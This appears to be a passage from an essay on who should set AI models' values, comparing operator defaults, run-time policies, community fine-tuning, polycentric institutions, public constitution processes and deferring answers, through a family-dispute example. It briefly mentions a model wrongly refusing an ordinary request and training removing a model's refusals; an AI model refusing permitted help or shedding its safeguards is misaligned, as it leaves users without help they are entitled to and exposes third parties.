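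Bengali has different words for "you" for different degrees of respect and closeness, while Swedes now use the same informal word for almost everyone. An assistant has to choose a form of address before it knows the user, so its developer needs to set a default. Once the user has expressed a wish, there is no good argument for a central decision, because the user is fully capable of deciding, the choice harms nobody else, and the model can easily change its tone. But some choices that look like tone also affect the substance. If a warmer reply leaves a parent thinking that a risky plan is safe, the developer has a reason to make sure that the model conveys the warning clearly in every style.

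## Ways to give operators, users and communities the decision

A developer that lets users change a default, such as how the model addresses them, hands them a small decision. It could hand over larger ones in several ways, which differ in who supplies the values, how those values reach the model, what control the developer keeps and who can correct a mistake. Companies already use some of these arrangements, while others exist only as proposals or simulations.

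### Defaults that operators and users can change

OpenAI's current Model Spec, dated 29 October 2026, consists largely of defaults. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address" while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. When instructions conflict, a ranking called the chain of command determines which one the model follows. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* give the order as Root, System, Developer, User and Guideline. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the previous one and found this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

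Root rules come only from the Spec, and nobody can override them in a conversation. System instructions also come from OpenAI but can vary between its products. "Developer" here means the operator. The user level holds the user's requests and the principles in the Spec that a user can explicitly set aside. Guidelines are weaker defaults that the model can set aside without being told to, for example when they don't suit the context.

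Suppose the operator of a family-advice app in Dhaka instructs the model to advise as a counsellor who gives great weight to elders' consent. By default the model should approach questions objectively, but operators and users may explicitly ask for a particular perspective, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The operator's instruction therefore replaces the default. A parent using the app then asks for advice that leaves the grandparents out. Her request would have overridden the default, but it ranks below the operator's instruction, so the model still gives great weight to the grandparents' consent.

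The operator's power also has limits. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI keeps firm limits where people need protection and leaves most other rules open to change. Root-level rules would presumably block an instruction to help relatives lock the daughter in her room, whoever gave it.

Even after applying the instructions from every level, the model still has a lot to decide. It has to judge how much "great weight" is, and whether the grandparents' threat to stop paying the fees is a refusal of consent or a form of pressure. It might also decide that the parent's request doesn't conflict with the operator's instruction, because the operator never considered a parent who had already consulted the grandparents. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* notes that the chain of command also covers incomplete instructions, especially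 for agents, which have to fill in details themselves.

The October version adds rules about what the model may infer. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a guessed preference never overrides an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level, and a one-off request is not a lasting preference. If the parent once wanted help with a humble letter to the grandparents, the model shouldn't conclude that she always wants to defer to them. When something is unclear, sensitive or expensive, the model should state its assumption or ask. The Spec's example is an agent that pays bills automatically but checks with the user when the payee's bank details have changed. By the same reasoning, an agent looking for the daughter's room should ask before paying a deposit that the parent can't recover.

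The Spec also warns against too much judgment. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, it says that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. The model may point out that a user might regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of regret as the user's decision. This gives users some protection, though the model still chooses when to raise such doubts. If training made the model quicker to warn daughters about leaving home than about staying, each warning could comply with the rule even though the warnings as a whole favoured the grandparents.

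Mowshowitz's main criticism is that in many of the new examples, several considerations already support the answer, so the examples don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. If that is right, how the model handles difficult cases depends on the rest of its training.

A user can correct the model within a conversation and an operator can correct its own product, but only OpenAI can change the defaults or move a rule between levels. In October OpenAI moved a principle about controlling the side effects of a model's actions from root level to user level. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though it may make little practical difference. OpenAI also concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, so a written right to override a default may not work in practice.

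This arrangement works best for people who know what they want and say so, since everyone else gets the default. It also gives authority to whoever holds the account, who may not represent the community. The operator of the app in Dhaka could be a company in another country, the parent generally can't see the operator's instructions, and the daughter isn't in the conversation.

### Policies that the model reads at run time

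OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 for organisations that want to write their own rules for classifying content. The model takes a written policy and a piece of content, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. An ordinary classifier learns its categories from labelled examples, so changing a rule usually means collecting new labels and retraining. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the organisation edits the policy, and the model applies the new wording to the next item.

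Suppose a student forum in Dhaka has its moderators review any post urging a young person to leave home without telling the family, while a forum in Malmö allows such posts. Both forums can use the same model with different policies. If the moderators in Dhaka find that their rule also catches posts about escaping violence at home, they can add an exception the same day.

The model is based on gpt-oss, a pair of models with downloadable weights. According to OpenAI's release notes, these are for people who want to run and customise models on their own infrastructure. A forum that keeps its own copy can change its policy without OpenAI's permission, and OpenAI can't alter that copy as it altered GPT-4o for everyone in April 2025.

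The forum supplies the rules, but the developer's training still determines how the model interprets them. A post might say, "Your aunt would understand if you told her afterwards." The model has to decide whether this urges secrecy and whether an aunt counts as family. The moderators can define these words, but the definitions will contain other words that need interpreting. The rules in a long policy will also sometimes conflict, and unless the forum ranks them, the model will choose between them.

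OpenAI acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still be more accurate than a model that reasons through a policy, and that the reasoning takes more time and computing power. A small community will seldom have that many examples, so it may accept lower accuracy in return for control. Moderation is also a much narrower task than giving advice. Moderators can check a verdict on a post against a sentence in their policy, but a family would have to settle a disagreement before it could write a policy for it.

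The arrangement does not ensure that a policy is fair to the people it affects. A religious forum could ban posts by people who have left the religion, and the model might apply that rule consistently. The people silenced by the rule would have to appeal to the moderators who wrote it, or to some authority outside the forum.

### Community fine-tuning and add-on weights

A community can also change the model itself by training it further on examples the community supplies. Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, argue for moving alignment closer to particular communities and uses, mainly out of concern about companies' power. A company that aligns a model decides which views in the training text the model will reproduce and which it will suppress, and a widely used model can then make the chosen views seem normal.

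Peter and Devlin say decentralised alignment needs a specific context of use, room for conflicting views, and real participation by the people concerned. They contrast a video game character with a chatbot that helps voters compare parties. An earlier project produced the general rule that an AI "should not pretend to know the user personally". That rule seems sensible for the voting chatbot, but it would spoil a game character who plays the user's old friend. Peter and Devlin think downloadable models partly make such tailoring possible, and point to existing versions for medicine and for interpreting memes.

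Full fine-tuning changes all the weights, which is expensive for a large model. A common alternative freezes them and trains a small addition. If *W* is one of the model's tables of weights, the adapted model uses

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

where *B* is tall and narrow and *A* is short and wide. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With *B* eight columns wide and *A* eight rows high, the two together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many. A community can store and share the addition separately, and remove it to get the original model back.

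Bommasani and colleagues' experiments showed that small additions can matter a good deal, and Bhatia and colleagues found that the choice of examples can quickly change a model's stance. Neither team tested whether a community could run the process itself.

But the original developer's influence may persist, as differences between starting models did in Murthy and colleagues' experiments. The regional models Wedgwood and colleagues tried were also worse at predicting local opinion than the best general models, so a community may have to choose between controlling its model and using a stronger one. And narrow training can change a model's behaviour in other areas. For example, if a village association trained a model on advice to obey one's elders, the model might also tell people to obey a fraudulent employer.

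If the association collects its examples by paying people to label replies, the labels may reflect the association's opinions instead of the labellers' own. Peter and Devlin report that annotators tend to put the norms they think their employer expects ahead of their own views, especially under heavy workloads. They also cite a warning about "participation-washing", in which a project looks inclusive because it uses people's labour but gives them no meaningful influence over the design.

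If the association holds the weights, it can correct mistakes by training again or removing the addition. A member who dislikes the result depends on the association, as she depended on the company before. Local training creates a new decision function that applies to everyone who uses the local model. This is a gain for subsidiarity if the association answers to its members, but a smaller one if a few grandparents run it.

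Outsiders have little protection, because anyone who can retrain a model can also train away its refusals. A developer that offers fine-tuning only on its own servers can check the training examples and withdraw the service, but then it keeps a veto. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) accept in *Positive Alignment* that one can reject paternalism without adopting what they call naive moral relativism, which means satisfying preferences whether or not they are appropriate. A community's wish to frighten a gay son into silence doesn't become acceptable just because the community trained the model itself.

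### Several base models with institutions in between

Laukkonen and colleagues, who include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want AI to help people flourish as well as avoid harming them. This makes it matter more who defines flourishing. They warn that a system with hidden beliefs about the good life could push users towards a narrow set of values and justify this as for their benefit. As a safeguard, they propose polycentric governance, which they describe as "many legitimate centers of oversight rather than one institutional or moral chokepoint".

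The institutions they discuss include public constitutions, competing frameworks for alignment, audits, ways to resolve disputes, and markets for middleware (software that sits between a base model and its users). They also want systems to work together well enough for people to combine or replace them. This is not a working system yet, and they present it as a research agenda rather than a full solution.

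For the two families, an association of family counsellors in Bangladesh could choose one of several base models, add its own guidance and examples, and publish them. An auditor could check that the product refuses to help with violence. A parent who thinks the advice is always too hard on daughters could complain to the association, which could change the guidance. If the base model is the cause, the association could switch to another supplier and keep its own material.

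The association resembles the guilds and societies that Pius XI wanted to preserve between the individual and the state. It knows more about local families than a developer does and has more bargaining power than an individual parent. The developer still controls the base model but has to persuade associations to keep using it.

Rival models share many errors, so an association that switched base models might find the same leaning in the new one. It could use its own examples to reduce a leaning it had noticed, but it might not notice one that every supplier's model shared, because it would have no model without that leaning for comparison.

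Somebody also has to decide which associations count as "legitimate", what the auditors check and who hears appeals against them. If one company or government does all of this, it becomes the new chokepoint. If nobody does, families may have to choose between dozens of advisers whose standards they can't assess.

Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish "consented guidance", in which people authorise a system to hold them to their own longer-term goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else sets the goals. They would let one person choose an assistant that only follows instructions and another choose one that encourages adherence to an ethical code. This protects an adult who can choose for herself, but it does less for a family when a parent chooses the assistant they will all use, or for students when their college chooses one to assess them.

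### Public input into the central document

A developer can keep one model and one specification but ask the public what the specification should contain. Collective Constitutional AI used the views of about 1,000 Americans to extend Anthropic's constitution. Peter and Devlin report that the public's version overlapped little with Anthropic's, and that the company adopted only one of the public's principles in its later models. OpenAI ran pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. It said the results informed some changes to an earlier Model Spec but did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

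Other projects have collected preferences from 1,500 English speakers, or are collecting views from about 15,000 people in five countries. Larger samples represent more people, but Peter and Devlin classify all of these projects as consultation because participants can't determine how the finished model behaves.

Beltoft and colleagues propose a process with more formal powers, using Denmark as their example. Citizens and developers would keep revising the constitution of a national model. Any citizen could propose or challenge a provision, and a committee of developers and randomly chosen citizens would decide. They object to leaving this work to the big companies because those companies' models are built for use everywhere and are in practice "fully accountable nowhere".

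The constitution would mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. Settled provisions are generally agreed on and include human rights and firm limits on the model. A contested provision has a main version and at least one minority version, each with a record of who supported it and why. An underdetermined provision leaves the matter open until the model is in use, for instance because the law differs between countries.

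Challengers who want a provision marked as contested must show that the disagreement persists after informed discussion, concerns values rather than facts, and is shared by a group rather than held by scattered individuals. Beltoft and colleagues put the burden of proof on the challengers so that the committee can't use the label to avoid hard decisions. Under subsidiarity, the burden would fall on whoever wants a single rule for everyone. Because a group must share the disagreement, a daughter who disagrees with everyone around her gets no minority version unless enough people like her organise.

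Beltoft and colleagues have tested the process only in simulation and have not trained a model on the result. The simulation had 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50, half of them developers, over 100 rounds of proposals. Some citizens acted in bad faith, proposing harmful provisions or flooding the committee with false claims of disagreement. A run passed if at least 90% of the adopted provisions were harmless, and the process counted as robust if at least 95% of runs passed. It stayed robust with up to 55% of citizens proposing harmful provisions, or up to 80% making false claims.

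These figures follow largely from what the simulation assumes about the committee. An honest member wrongly votes for a harmful proposal 15% of the time, and a member acting in bad faith votes for it 95% of the time. If a share *b* of the committee acts in bad faith, the expected share of votes for a harmful proposal is

0.15(1 − *b*) + 0.95*b* = 0.15 + 0.8*b*

This reaches the half needed for adoption when *b* is about 0.44. The simulation assumes all developers are honest, so if they hold three quarters of the seats, *b* can't exceed 0.25 and the process is safe even if every citizen acts in bad faith. In runs where at least three quarters of citizens acted in bad faith, the typical share of harmless provisions was 100% when developers held three quarters of the seats, 58% when they held half, and 0% when they held a quarter.

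Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that the safest committee gives citizens the least power. By the same arithmetic, if developers with bad intentions held half the seats, their votes and the honest citizens' mistakes would give a harmful proposal an expected 55% of the vote. The simulation therefore measures how much protection trustworthy developers could provide, and offers little reassurance to people who distrust the developers.

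Workload was a problem even when everyone was honest. The committee could handle 20 items a round and finished with an average of 465 still waiting. Only 77% of the harmless proposals made it into the document. A real committee could meet more often, but someone would have to pay for the extra meetings.

Public input could still improve fit considerably. In the example of Ashton and Burley, the towns wanted 2 and 8, and an adaptive centre moved each answer halfway towards its own value of 9. Suppose an assembly of both towns persuades the centre to adopt 5 instead. Ashton then gets 3.5 and Burley gets 6.5, so each town's loss is 2.25. The average loss was 6.25 when the centre's value was 9, and each town's loss would be 4 if it decided for itself with a typical error of 2. On fit alone, both towns should prefer a centre with a value of 5 to their own councils.

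But Ashton still can't make its answer a 2 without winning a vote in an assembly it shares with Burley, and winning would change Burley's answer too. A mistake in the document also affects everyone who uses the model until the committee acts and the developer retrains. A national process is still an improvement, because it moves the decision from a worldwide company to a country. But within that country the decision is as centralized as before, even if the people the document governs have more say in it.

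The minority versions could change this. Beltoft and colleagues suggest that a model might use the main version by default and keep the minority ones as settings for the places where they apply. Ashton could then have its own answer if it were allowed to choose the setting. They leave the question of who chooses to those who train and deploy the model.

### Answers that leave the decision open

A developer can train the model not to settle a disputed question, instead of changing who writes the values. For contested provisions, Beltoft and colleagues propose that the model could present the range of reasonable positions, or abstain and defer to a person. They did not test either approach in their simulation.

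For the parent in Sweden, a range of views might include letting the daughter decide, asking her to finish the year first, and helping her move if she pays part of the rent. This gives the parent more options than a single recommendation would, and it can suggest a compromise she hadn't considered. But the developer's training affects which positions the model treats as reasonable, which it puts first and which it describes most attractively. The model may also lean towards one of them, as Claude usually did when it set out several views in Pourdavood's tests.

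Training can reduce the variety of a model's answers, so a developer that wants its model to present minority views may have to train it to do so, and would then have to choose which minorities to represent.

A model could also vary its recommendation at random, so that the same family dispute sometimes gets one answer and sometimes another. Suppose all copies share an error with a typical size of 2 on the ten-point scale, and the developer adds independent random variation of the same size to each reply. The correlation between two copies' errors is the shared part of the variance divided by the total:

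*r* = 2² / (2² + 2²) = 0.5

The correlation has fallen from 1 to 0.5, so by the formula for effective judges a million copies now count as two judges instead of one. But the copies look more independent only because the developer has added errors that they don't share, which makes the advice worse. Each family's typical error has risen from 2 to √8, or about 2.8, and the average of all the replies is still wrong by 2.

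Two counsellors differ partly because each has learned something about the families nearby. Varying a model's answers at random uses no such knowledge. It also gives no one in Ashton or Burley a say, since the developer decides how much the answers vary and around what average.

Randomness has some uses. If a model wrongly refuses to tell the daughter how to rent a room, she may get an answer by asking again, which wouldn't work if every copy always refused. Asking again may also work for someone seeking a poison, so a developer would have to exclude dangerous subjects from the randomness. Varied advice can also show which recommendations work better, if somebody records what happened to the families. The families would then be subjects of an experiment, so they should probably be asked first.

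An ensemble combines the answers of several models. If nine models have errors of equal size with an average correlation of 0.39, as in Kohli's tests of sentence meaning, averaging their answers reduces the typical error by about a third, compared with two thirds if the errors were independent. This could help with a factual question, such as whether the daughter can afford the rent. On a question of values, it produces a compromise between developers. Whoever builds the ensemble chooses the models and their weights, so the family has a part in the decision only if it makes those choices.

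Returning the question to the people involved can bring in information and authority that the model lacks. An assistant could ask the parent whether the daughter has seen the budget, whose consent the family thinks it needs, and what the parent would regret most. It could then help with whatever the family decides. Beltoft and colleagues think deferring to a human is often right for high-stakes uses in the public sector. A college could have the model summarise a student's request to defer a year, let a member of staff decide, and give the student a right of appeal.

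Returning a question to the person who asked it takes time, and it can be unhelpful if she asked because she didn't know what to think. A model that returned every question would be of little use, so it has to judge which ones to return, and its developer's training shapes that judgment too. The question may also go back to the wrong person. Asking the parent respects the parent but doesn't consult the daughter, and asking the college doesn't consult its students.

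The table compares the six arrangements. Its entries are judgments based on the evidence above, since no trial has tested them side by side.

| Arrangement | Fit with local conditions | Local control | Correction of mistakes | Protection of third parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults that operators and users can change | Good for people who say what they want; others get the developer's default | Real, but within limits the developer sets | Users correct a conversation, operators a product, and only the developer the default | Fairly strong, if the model obeys the firm limits |
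| Policies read at run time | Good for cases the policy foresees | High over the rules, lower over how the model reads them | Fast, because the community can edit the policy | Depends on the community that writes the policy |
| Community fine-tuning | Possibly very good, depending on the examples and the base model | High if the community holds the weights | The community can retrain the model or remove the addition | Weak, because retraining can remove refusals |
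| Several base models with intermediary institutions (proposed) | Possibly good, though suppliers may share leanings | High if members control the institution | Complaints to the institution, or a change of supplier | Depends on audits and shared minimum standards |
| Public input into the central document | Better on average, but still one document | A share of influence over a decision for everyone | Slow, and it changes the model for everyone at once | Strong if the document protects rights and the committee is honest |
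| Answers that leave the decision open | Best when the model asks about the case; random variation adds nothing | High when the question goes back to the people affected, low for random or combined answers | Users can reject an answer, but not change how the model chooses what to leave open | Weak without separate rules on dangerous requests |
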